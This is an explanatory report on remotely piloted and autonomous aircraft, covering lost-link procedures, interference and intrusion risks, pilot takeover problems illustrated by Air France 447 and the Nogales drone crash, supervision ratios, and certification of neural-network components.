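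A lost radio link is sometimes never restored. In 2017 a relief crew took over a U.S. Air Force drone 16 hours into its mission and lost both video and control within a minute of sitting down. The Air Force never found the aircraft. Being able to change crews during a flight is one of the main advantages of a control room, but this handover went wrong even though the crews had briefed each other as usual.

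### What the aircraft does when the link fails

Procedures differ between operators, but US and international guidance has settled on much the same sequence. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study, describe the versions from RTCA and from an ICAO working paper of 2020. Together with the Fijian draft, they give these steps:

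1. Monitors in the aircraft and the ground station detect that signals have stopped, or that they are arriving too late or with too many errors for safe control. They alert the pilot.
2. The aircraft continues as before for a set time, in case the link returns. The ICAO paper proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.
3. When that time runs out, the link is officially lost. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers what has happened, and the pilot contacts them by another channel.
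4. The aircraft generally stays on its current route a little longer, so that controllers can move other traffic out of the way.
5. It then follows instructions loaded before take-off or updated while the link still worked. If it was arriving at an airport, it flies to the last point that a controller had cleared it to and then to the start of a published approach.
6. It flies the approach and lands automatically.
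7. If the link returns before then, the pilot has to take a deliberate action to resume control, and agrees with controllers how the aircraft will rejoin its normal route.

Small drones have simpler options. ASTM (2022), a standards body, defines a "fly-away protection system" that brings a drone safely to the surface or keeps it inside its permitted area. An operator can also end the flight deliberately, for example with a parachute. A loaded cargo aircraft over a city needs a runway, or at least an emergency site that the pilot chose in advance.

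Controllers need time to notice that an aircraft has lost its radio link. *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012) presents a simple model based on measurements of how quickly controllers noticed a radio-failure code on their screens. They took 57 seconds on average, and in the model 2.6% of them would still have missed the code when the aircraft made its first turn three minutes later. Waiting four minutes would cut that share to about 0.6%. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution of reaction times, and the 2.6% fell to almost nothing when the team used a bell curve.

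An FAA study with controllers recommended telling them about a lost link within two minutes and then allowing at least four minutes before the aircraft turns. Under the ICAO paper's proposal for cruising aircraft, the transponder code would not change for the first four minutes, so the pilot would have to telephone controllers to notify them within two. In another FAA simulation, set near airports, controllers rated lost-link routes effective when designers based them on published instrument procedures, which controllers already know.

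Sakakeeny and colleagues tested how much such a route would disrupt other traffic by flying 99 simulated Cessna Caravans into Fort Worth Alliance, a busy Texas cargo airport, among recordings of about 4,700 real flights from one morning in January 2022. They counted a conflict for each aircraft that came within three nautical miles and 1,000 feet of a Caravan. The recorded aircraft could not react, so each conflict represents an aircraft that a controller or its own pilot would have had to move. On most routes, a Caravan with a lost link had a median of three conflicts. On the route from the south-east, the standard procedure sent it over Dallas-Fort Worth International, and the median rose to six. A detour around the busy airspace brought it back to three.

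That study also shows that an aircraft that loses its radio link may have few places to land. The researchers assumed that it would need the most precise radio landing system, because nobody aboard could look for the runway. Alliance has one at only one end of one runway, so the simulated aircraft had to land there whatever the wind. Regulators had certified even that system only for flights with a crew.

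### Why remote piloting needs onboard automation

An aeroplane that loses its radio link cannot stop in mid-air and wait for the link to be restored. If the link can fail at any moment, the aircraft must be able to stay stable, follow a route, keep clear of other traffic and the ground, land and come to a stop without help. Those are most of the functions that an aircraft with no pilot at all would need. Remote piloting therefore does not avoid the difficult work of onboard automation, and an operator who moves the pilot to the ground before that work is done is relying on the link never to fail for long.

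ICAO's standards reflect this reasoning. According to its progress report in the ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023), an aircraft that loses its link must be able to fly a predictable, preset profile. Aircraft flying under instrument rules must also carry a system that avoids collisions automatically when the link is lost, unless the remote pilot can meet that responsibility another way.

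The preset route doesn't help on the runway, where the aircraft has no time to wait for the link to return. In 2023, the ground station of another MQ-9 lost the uplink three seconds after the aircraft touched down normally. Automatic lost-link software took over, but the accident still cost $21.5 million, according to the U.S. Air Force. A civil aircraft would need software that can steer it to a stop from any point in the landing.

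Supporters of remote piloting can reply that the automation has to cope alone only briefly and rarely. It never has to handle every emergency, because a person will nearly always be available. Some invented figures show how strong this reply is. Suppose that:

- an aircraft loses its link once per 1,000 flight hours, for six minutes each time
- something happens that only a person can handle once per 10,000 flight hours

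Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so the link is down for 1/10,000 of the time. If the two events are independent, they coincide at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000 per hour,

or once in 100 million flight hours. The reply also holds for the automation's reliability. Equipment that works unsupervised for only 1/10,000 of the time could fail at 10,000 times the rate that regulators would accept from equipment that is always alone, and still cause no more accidents. An onboard system that failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours would then meet the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is a large saving, although the aircraft still needs the same list of functions.

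But the events are unlikely to be independent. A severe storm can weaken a satellite signal just when the route needs replanning. An electrical fault can disable the radio along with the instruments, and an aircraft that rolls out of control may turn its antenna away from the satellite. Suppose that 1% of the situations needing a person share a cause with the loss of the link. The two then coincide at a rate of

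1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour,

or once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Nearly all the risk now comes from shared causes, and a better link hardly reduces it. If the operator improved the link to one loss in 100,000 hours, the accidental coincidences would become a hundred times rarer, but the total would stay at about one in a million.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the aircraft. If one in ten of these coincidences killed someone, the link would cause a fatal accident every 10 million hours, about the rate at which airlines have fatal accidents from all causes. US general aviation has one about every 164,000 hours, so the same risk would add less than 2% to its fatal accident rate. The invented figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the 1% matters most. Nobody can measure it in a short trial, so engineers have to look for shared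 causes one by one, such as a radio and instruments that draw power from the same supply.

The example also leaves out permanent losses. If one loss in 100 were permanent, an aircraft would have to land unaided once every 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would have about one such landing a year.

### Interference, intrusion and tampering

An attacker can choose when to strike, so neither calculation applies to deliberate attacks. The most common attacks today target satellite navigation, which aircraft use under both routes. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft, and the receiver has no way to check who sent them. Jamming drowns them out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that can give the aircraft a wrong position. Incidents have increased, particularly around conflict zones, according to EASA's *European Plan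 for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025). Governments around the Baltic Sea told ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Most of those flights landed normally because airliners have other ways to navigate and crews who can use them.

Remote pilots are less able to notice a false position. A crew in clear weather can look out of the window, whereas a remote pilot sees the position that the aircraft reports. Controllers may spot the error on radar, but they can't correct an aircraft whose link has also failed. Satellite navigation could be a shared cause like the one in the example, because the international rules require time stamps on command messages and many communications systems take their time from navigation satellites. A well-designed link would have a backup clock.

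Onboard automation is vulnerable as well. Garmin's Autoland needs a satellite position to find the runway, and the F-16's ground-collision system uses one to place the jet on its terrain map. A false position could lead either system to do the wrong thing with nobody checking it.

An intruder might also try to take over the command link or the ground station, which ICAO's authentication rules are meant to prevent. Many countries wrote their hijacking laws for attackers inside the cabin, and those laws need updating to cover a takeover from outside the aircraft, as the Law Commission has recommended for Britain.

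Insiders are harder to keep out because they already have permission to use the system. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) that weak safeguards had put the surveillance systems and missions of US border-patrol drones at greater risk from "trusted insiders and external sources". The audit covered surveillance data, not flight control, but it shows that a well-funded government operator can neglect basic security.

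Automated aircraft also depend on whoever writes, tests and delivers their software. A hostile change or an honest mistake at the manufacturer or a supplier could arrive in an ordinary update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights because their office systems failed. Aircraft makers release software far more slowly and test it much more thoroughly, which makes such an event less likely but does not limit how far it would spread.

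### How many aircraft one breach could reach

The two routes differ in how widely an attack could spread.

| What the attacker reaches | Aircraft at risk with pilots aboard | Aircraft at risk with remote pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation in one region | All those that rely on it there | The same |
| The command link's frequency in one area | None | All those using that frequency there |
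| One cockpit or one ground station | One | As many as that station controls |
| An operator's control centre or its link provider | None that the attacker could steer | Possibly every aircraft the centre or provider is serving |
| The onboard software at its source | All those that install it | The same |

With pilots aboard, tampered software is the threat that could affect the most aircraft. It could reach every aircraft of a type, but only after the update had passed the maker's tests and airlines had installed it, so people would have several chances to catch it. A crew might also be able to switch off the affected function. A breach of a control centre would probably reach fewer aircraft, but it would immediately affect those already in flight. If a centre had 20 pilots on duty, each overseeing five aircraft, an intruder who gained control of all the stations could reach 100 aircraft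 within minutes, compared with the one aircraft that an airline pilot could deliberately crash.

Remotely piloted aircraft depend on both onboard software and a command link, so they are exposed to the dangers of each. An aircraft that nobody can intervene in could do without the link and avoid its dangers. But most operators would want some way to send the aircraft a new route if its destination closes, and an intruder could try to use that too.

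### Defences and their limits

Encryption and authentication make it very hard for an outsider to send a false command, but they do not protect against jamming or an insider with valid credentials. A second link on a different frequency, through a different company, protects against one provider's failure and makes jamming harder. If both links end in the same building, however, a power cut or an intruder there can disable them together. International rules also require providers to monitor for interference in real time and act on it immediately, but it may be impossible to switch off a jammer found in a conflict zone.

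The best protection against satellite interference is navigation that does not use satellites. Inertial instruments, which track position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, cannot be jammed, but their error typically grows by about a nautical mile an hour, too much for a landing. Ground radio beacons and landing beams are precise enough. European rules are due to restrict most conventional procedures from June 2030 in favour of satellite-based ones, but EASA has concluded that it needs to amend the rules, partly because of their effect on basic radio-beam landings. Keeping the older equipment costs money, but it would help every aircraft in the region, however it is piloted.

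Operators can limit the harm one person or station can do by requiring a second person to approve unusual commands and by capping the number of aircraft per station, but both measures add staff and so reduce the savings that make remote piloting attractive. Manufacturers can release software to a few aircraft first and have someone outside the company check each version. These steps work well against mistakes but are weaker against a hidden change designed to stay inactive until a chosen date.

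Designers can also give the aircraft limits that no command from the ground can override, such as preventing it from descending below the height of the terrain except on an approach to a runway. This limit would stop an intruder or a suicidal remote pilot from flying the aircraft into a mountain, but it would also stop an honest pilot from landing a crippled aircraft in a field. Designers could allow an exception for such landings, but an attacker would then look for a way to trigger it.

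## Whether a person can take over in time

Both routes rely on a person stepping in when automation fails, and that person may have had little to do for hours. An exception that lets a remote pilot land a crippled aircraft in a field helps only if the pilot notices the failure in time. Cockpit pilots have the same problem when an autopilot suddenly hands back control.

### Why taking over is hard

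People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. People also watch less closely when equipment is reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did a steering task and a fuel task while an automatic system monitored engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. These volunteers were not pilots, but their system failed far more often than an airliner's autopilot does, so a pilot has even less reason to check.

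A pilot who has stopped steering tends to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing, why, and what it will do next. A pilot flying by hand updates this knowledge all the time, but one who was only watching has to rebuild it after the alarm sounds, while the aircraft keeps moving.

The alarm itself can startle the pilot, and startled people make quick, large movements and reason badly for some seconds. Training helps only so much, because pilots in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on failures that airlines routinely practise. The pilots responded well when a failure was presented as it usually is in training, but much less consistently when it was a surprise.

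Skills fade without practice, some faster than others. In another of Casner's experiments, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures, both of which a pilot must be able to do when the automation fails.

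### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At about 2:02 the captain left for a rest, and two co-pilots took over. They were attentive, warning the cabin crew about turbulence and turning slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather.

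Then ice crystals most likely blocked the airspeed probes. The computers received conflicting speeds and disconnected the autopilot. They also switched the flight controls to a backup mode that lacks the usual protection against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up |
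| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose is rising to 11 degrees, and the aircraft soon climbs at thousands of feet per minute |
| 2:10:36 | One speed display is right again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 2:11:37 | The other co-pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once without saying so |
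| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The speed readings become invalid, which silences the stall warning |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

The crew had 46 seconds between the first alarm and the continuous stall warning. If they had held a normal cruising attitude and adjusted the thrust, the airspeed readings would have returned while the aircraft was still flying safely.

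The BEA considers the surprise normal for any crew, and attributes the abruptness with which the pilot first pulled back on the stick to startle and a lack of practice at high altitude. It has no firm explanation for why he kept pulling. He may have feared flying too fast, or believed that an A330 could not stall, which is nearly true in the normal control mode. The guidance bars on his display also disappeared and then came back, at times showing a climb command.

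The cockpit alerts gave the two pilots little help. The warning screen listed several failures but did not show that the speed readings were unreliable. An alert tone sounded for 34 of those 46 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but it brought the stall warning back.

Other crews had met the same fault in cruise and survived. BEA found that most of them had also thought the stall warning irrelevant, and that none had carried out the prescribed emergency manoeuvre. This matters more than one crew's mistakes because the designers and the airline were relying on a response that pilots did not give.

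The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes during each, that comes to under three hours, less than 1% of his time in the air, and none of it at cruising altitude.

The captain arrived 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and never identified the stall. BEA says that to identify it he would have had to ask the co-pilots what had happened, and there was no time. A remote supervisor who switches to an aircraft already in trouble would be in much the same position and would see the same false speeds.

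### A takeover from the control room

The crew of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales had a little more time. The pilot's console had frozen, and switching control to the console beside it shut off the fuel. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the recorded times.

Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. A camera operator normally used that console, where one lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle position. When the console controlled the aircraft, the same lever worked the fuel valve, and the middle position closed it. An engine warning appeared four seconds after the switch. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The pilot and a technician decided that the second console had frozen too, so they cut the command link to make the aircraft follow its lost-link routine. All data from the aircraft stopped at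 03:35:03, two minutes and six seconds after the switch.

The routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the Predator's engine had stopped and it could not climb. It glided out of range of the ground antenna. On battery power it also shut down its satellite link, which the automatic engine restart needed. It came down within 100 yards of a house.

The failsafe suited the fault the crew thought they had. But according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the second console was working, and the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had done so in 2004, after the same kind of mistake in a similar aircraft. At Nogales, however, the upper screen was not showing engine data, the lower one mixed urgent warnings with trivial ones, and every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard it and thought it meant a lost satellite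 connection.

The pilot was in a hurry and had skipped the checklist, which called for matching the levers first and for a pilot at each console. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no such lever to match, but only 27 on this model. The pilot was supposed to fly it only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building across the ramp. On arriving, the instructor saw that the levers were wrong, but the crew had already cut the link. One of the main attractions of a control room is that colleagues can help, but in this case the help came minutes too late.

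The investigators also blamed the organisations, because the consoles had frozen 16 times in under five months without anyone finding the cause. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, identifies further underlying errors that the NTSB did not address.

### What experiments have measured

Few experiments put onboard and remote pilots through the same emergency, so they have to be compared indirectly. Designers of airliners' collision-avoidance systems assume that a pilot starts to follow an instruction to climb or descend within about five seconds. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, reports that about 15 military drone pilots took 12.1 seconds on average to send an avoiding manoeuvre after a traffic alert when controlling one aircraft.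 This does not show that remote pilots are slower, because these pilots had to choose the manoeuvre themselves and often had time to consult a controller first. A satellite link adds about half a second for a round trip, which is small compared with either figure.

In the same NASA experiment, each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions in simulated busy Californian airspace, with one, three and five aircraft, while also running surveillance tasks. The average response time rose to 15.0 seconds with three aircraft and 15.2 with five, but some responses took much longer. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one they were already looking at, and took about 30 seconds to respond for the other. They took 15 seconds when the aircraft they were not looking at was the only one with a conflict.

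Overall, the pilots still kept a safe distance from other traffic, though they did their other work much less efficiently. But they faced six conflicts in each 40-minute session. A supervisor who sees one conflict a month would probably respond more slowly, and no short experiment can show by how much.

*Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), a study for the FAA, compared three licensed pilots with three people who had never flown, all controlling a simulated electric aircraft from a ground station. The results seem to suggest that it hardly matters who is at the controls, but the non-pilots used much more advanced automation. The pilots, who had between 315 and 7,600 flight hours, used simplified controls and an autopilot like those in current light aircraft.

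The non-pilots' approaches had smaller errors in height and position. However, the automation flew those approaches from start to finish, whereas the pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and land by hand. The result therefore compares automated with manual control, and is weak evidence of which group had more flying skill.

The emergencies have the same limitation. In one, the battery's cooling failed, and the aircraft shut off its rotors when the battery reached 70°C. All three pilots turned back too late to reach the landing site. The automation flew all three non-pilots back, and the researchers had checked beforehand that nothing the operator did would interfere. The pilots' display did not show how fast the battery was heating, and the warning stayed yellow until it was too late to land. Two of the three pilots had airline experience, where a yellow warning normally means that action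 can wait. When a battery pack failed outright and the warning was red, all six people returned safely.

The experiment did not test the advanced automation with pilots using it, or what the non-pilots would have done if it had failed. The second omission is more serious, because a takeover begins when the automation fails. The researchers had placed a jet on the runway, and all three non-pilots saw it during the approach, but one of the pilots noticed it only while flying over it. People who supervise the automation instead of steering may have more attention for what is outside, though six people are too few to establish that.

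### How many aircraft one person can watch

The supervision ratio is the number of aircraft that one remote pilot oversees. NASA sees having one pilot manage several aircraft as a possible answer to growing cargo demand, pilot shortages and cost. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what limits the ratio.

Suppose each aircraft needs a person's help once in ten hours, for 15 minutes. While the supervisor is helping one aircraft, the chance that any particular other aircraft asks for help is about

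1/10 × 1/4 = 1/40, or 2.5%.

While a supervisor of three aircraft is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs help is 1 − 0.975², or about 5%. For a supervisor of ten, it is 1 − 0.975⁹, or about 20%. Two aircraft would need help at once about every 68 hours of work for the supervisor of three, and about every five hours for the supervisor of ten. Many requests, such as one for a new route, can wait a few minutes, but an engine fire cannot.

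Yet the supervisor of ten would be busy helping only a quarter of the time. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) cites research in which remote pilots did worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. On the invented figures, the supervisor would need 16 aircraft to be busy 40% of the time, and almost a third of the requests would then coincide with another. If emergencies are the supervisor's only work, no ratio of aircraft to supervisors both keeps the supervisor alert and leaves enough time to deal with them.

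Routine work fills some of the gap, but it can also form a queue. Saephan and Sadler, both at NASA, modelled the radio calls that a remote pilot makes for a fleet of air taxis. In their model the average wait before the pilot can start a call is

s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average length of a call and ρ the share of time the pilot is busy. Their calls took about 14 seconds. A pilot who is busy 40% of the time would keep a call waiting about 9 seconds, one who is busy 70% of the time 33 seconds, and one who is busy 90% of the time about two minutes. In the experiment that supplied their data, 12 pilots each handled four or 12 simulated aircraft. With 12, their ratings of their own workload came close to the top of the scale, and errors such as using the wrong call sign were common with both numbers.

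Teams can do better than individuals. If five supervisors share 15 aircraft, and any of them can take the next request, the chance that all five are already busy is about one in 30,000. The chance that a supervisor handling three aircraft alone is already busy is 5%. Each handover takes time, however, because the new person has to find out what is going on.

All of these figures assume that aircraft get into trouble independently, but a storm can close an airport to every aircraft heading there. If all ten of one supervisor's aircraft need a new plan at once and each plan takes 15 minutes, the last aircraft waits two and a quarter hours. Sharing the work helps much less then, because the other supervisors are busy with the same storm. Five supervisors sharing 15 aircraft would need three rounds, and the last five aircraft would wait half an hour.

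If one request in ten comes from a shared event such as a storm, the chance that a request coincides with another rises from 5% to about 15% with three aircraft per supervisor, and from 20% to about 28% with ten. Operators can reduce these overlaps by spreading each supervisor's aircraft over several regions, adding staff when bad weather is forecast, or having the aircraft reroute themselves. Automatic rerouting would help most, but it leaves a difficult judgement to the software.

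Flight tests have so far involved few aircraft per person. At NASA's Langley Research Center, researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one, according to the magazine Aerospace America. They then used simulation to study people supervising several aircraft each.

Wisk plans to have one supervisor for every three of its air taxis, a ratio it considers essential to an affordable service, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). In July 2026 the company announced that it had tested this ratio in a simulation with NASA. The partners connected Wisk's laboratory to a NASA air traffic control simulator and simulated flights between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. Controllers used their existing tools and spoke directly to Wisk's supervisors, both in normal flights and when things went wrong. Wisk (2026)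 says the teams recorded response times, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness and workload.

The company has published none of those results. It says in its announcement that the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio, but does not give a response time, a workload score or the number of supervisors who took part. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (AIN and Ryan, 2026) lists the same measurements without figures. The test may have gone well, but outsiders cannot tell how much time the supervisors had to spare, or whether several aircraft ever needed help at once. Wisk has not said when it will try the ratio in flight.

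### Removing the takeover, or keeping the pilot active

Designers can arrange a task so that nobody has to take it over, as they did with the automatic pull-up in fighters. This makes most sense when time is short. The Air France crew lost control of their aircraft in under a minute, and even drone pilots who were expecting conflicts needed 12 to 15 seconds to begin avoiding one. Equipment should therefore handle any failure that needs a response in less than a minute or so.

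Some designs and proposals reduce how much depends on a person reacting in time. After Air France 447, Airbus developed a backup that calculates airspeed from the wing's angle to the air and the aircraft's weight instead of from the probes. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB asked for an engine that could restart itself if the control link was lost. Another proposal was to prevent a switch between consoles while their levers were in different positions.

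This reply favours automating functions aboard the aircraft and leaves a remote pilot mainly slow decisions, such as where to divert. It is still weak in emergencies that nobody foresaw. But the FAA concedes that traditional methods of assessing failures leave out the range of pilot behaviour, so a designer who still relies on a pilot taking over may have little evidence that this will work.

Martos and Duerksen favour extensive automation, but they would still have a person check the landing area and approve every landing when the aircraft is about 50 feet up, because sensors and databases can miss a hazard. An aircraft descending at five feet per second would reach the ground about ten seconds later. A supervisor of three aircraft would need to be watching the right one already, and could not approve the landing if the link were lost. They would also accept an observer at the landing site,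 which solves both problems but requires paying someone to be there.

The alternative is to keep the person active. Pilots can fly some approaches by hand, choose a route instead of approving the computer's suggestion, and practise handling failures they don't expect. This is a reason to keep two pilots in the cockpit who still do much of the flying. If they are replaced, it favours remote piloting over onboard autonomy, because a control room can rotate people before they tire and have a simulator next door. In the European study of one-pilot cruise, by contrast, pilots flying alone were bored throughout.

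But it favours remote piloting only when each pilot handles few aircraft, and the savings come from each pilot handling many. Adding aircraft could keep a supervisor busy, but each one would also make it more likely that two need help at once. Giving the supervisor more of the work on fewer aircraft avoids this but requires more supervisors.

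## What certifiers and auditors can verify

A company that wants one supervisor to watch three air taxis, or an autopilot to land with no pilot watching, has to convince a regulator that this is safe. Regulators have well-tested methods for checking conventional equipment, but these work poorly for software that learns from examples and for people whose job is to step in when something fails.

### How a conventional system gets approved

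The manufacturer begins with a hazard assessment, grading each possible failure by its effect. The grade sets the maximum allowed failure rate, which is one in a billion flight hours for the worst class. Its engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause the effect, and use it to divide the allowed rate among the parts.

Redundancy makes such low failure rates attainable. If a computer fails once in 10,000 hours, two independent ones fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, and three about once in a trillion. But three computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment. To reduce this risk, Airbus gave the A320 flight computers of different types, with programs written by separate teams, though separate teams still make similar mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy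 Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

Software doesn't wear out, so certifiers do not normally give it a failure rate. Instead, according to Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), they require a careful process that becomes more rigorous as the effect of a possible failure becomes more severe. The levels of rigor run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

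Under the standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. An auditor can therefore trace any line of code to a requirement or a justification for keeping it. At level A, engineers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must check much of the work.

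The process catches code that departs from its requirements, but it is less likely to catch requirements that are wrong. The A330 software that pushed down the nose of Qantas Flight 72 did what its designers had specified, but they had not foreseen two spikes in the data 1.2 seconds apart.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires T to be at least about 3/r. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need about 3,000 years to fly that many hours.

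| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About a day |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About four months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,000 years |

A single failure would raise the last figure to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, any change to the software also restarts the count, so the manufacturer would have to leave it unchanged for 3,000 years.

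Flight testing can support claims about minor and major failures, but rarely about hazardous or catastrophic ones. Simulators run faster than real time, but they cover only the weather, traffic and faults that their developers anticipated. For claims that neither method can support, certifiers depend on understanding the design and the reasoning behind it.

### What learned components break

A neural network is a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers show it examples, such as pictures of runways, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, so no line of the finished program describes a runway.

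The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that neural networks break the links from requirement to design, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code fails too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can score 100%. They also warn that a network may behave slightly differently when engineers move it from the powerful computers used for training to a small one on the aircraft. The three work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, all of which would gain from a workable approval process.

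A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong. Engineers can therefore set a limit on that rate. Pai gives the example of a network that detects "no entry" signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The crew are also watching for the signs, so losing the alert is a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 hours. After that limit is divided among the possible causes, the network receives 12 images of each sign and is allowed to miss about one sign in 5,000.

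In an invented example, the network misses one image in ten, and the system needs six detections in 12 images to confirm a sign. If the misses were independent, the system would overlook one sign in 20,000, well within a limit of one in 5,000. But the misses are not independent, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it every time, the system overlooks five times as many signs as the limit allows, and taking more images would not help.

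The FAA separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adjusting themselves. A certifier can assess each version of a learned system once. A learning system would soon differ from the version the certifier approved, and the FAA treats the certification of such systems as a research topic.

### What regulators want instead

European and American regulators want makers to first state the function's operating domain and then show that their data cover all the conditions in it. This quickly becomes hard as the number of conditions grows. If engineers divide each condition into ten ranges, five conditions give 100,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion.

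Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, show how to reduce the number of combinations to check. They worked with a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Another aircraft far above is no threat if the two will pass each other within a few seconds, so they could drop that combination. Removing all such cases shrank the space to be checked by about 60%. The method also lists every combination not yet tested.

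Their criterion counts a combination as covered if it contains a single tested case. The network could still be wrong elsewhere in the same range, and the researchers say that coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour. The method also cannot include a condition that nobody listed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing the boundary from recorded data, so that it reflects conditions aircraft have met. A monitor could then detect when a flight leaves those conditions. Conditions too rare to appear in the recordings would fall outside the boundary, which is safe if the aircraft has a safe way to respond to them.

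EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for checking the training itself. The maker records where its data came from and who labelled them, tests the network on data kept apart from the training set, and estimates how much worse it will do on new inputs. The maker must also be able to identify the data and settings that produced each version, and show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving developers little guidance on how to turn assumptions about flying conditions into this evidence.

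Learning assurance, like the conventional software process, gives confidence in how the maker worked, but good training practice can still produce a network with a dangerous gap. The FAA has complained that the industry's draft standard focuses too much on process and too little on the finished product. The agency wants makers to measure the trained network's expected error and how far its output shifts when the input changes slightly.

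A run-time monitor avoids some of these problems. It is a simple component, verified in the conventional way, that checks the network in flight and switches to a safe alternative if the network crosses a limit. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000, the pair would fail once in a billion hours, again assuming that their failures are independent.

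Much depends on whether the monitor can detect an error. It can easily detect that a commanded bank is too steep, but it needs a separate source, such as the satellite position, to detect that the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway. It also needs a safe alternative to switch to. Abandoning an approach is usually safe at 500 feet, but there may be no safe alternative just after touchdown on a short runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, assesses run-time monitoring among other methods and concludes that certification still needs significant advances before AI and machine-learning systems can go into safety-critical use.

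### A neural network with a checker

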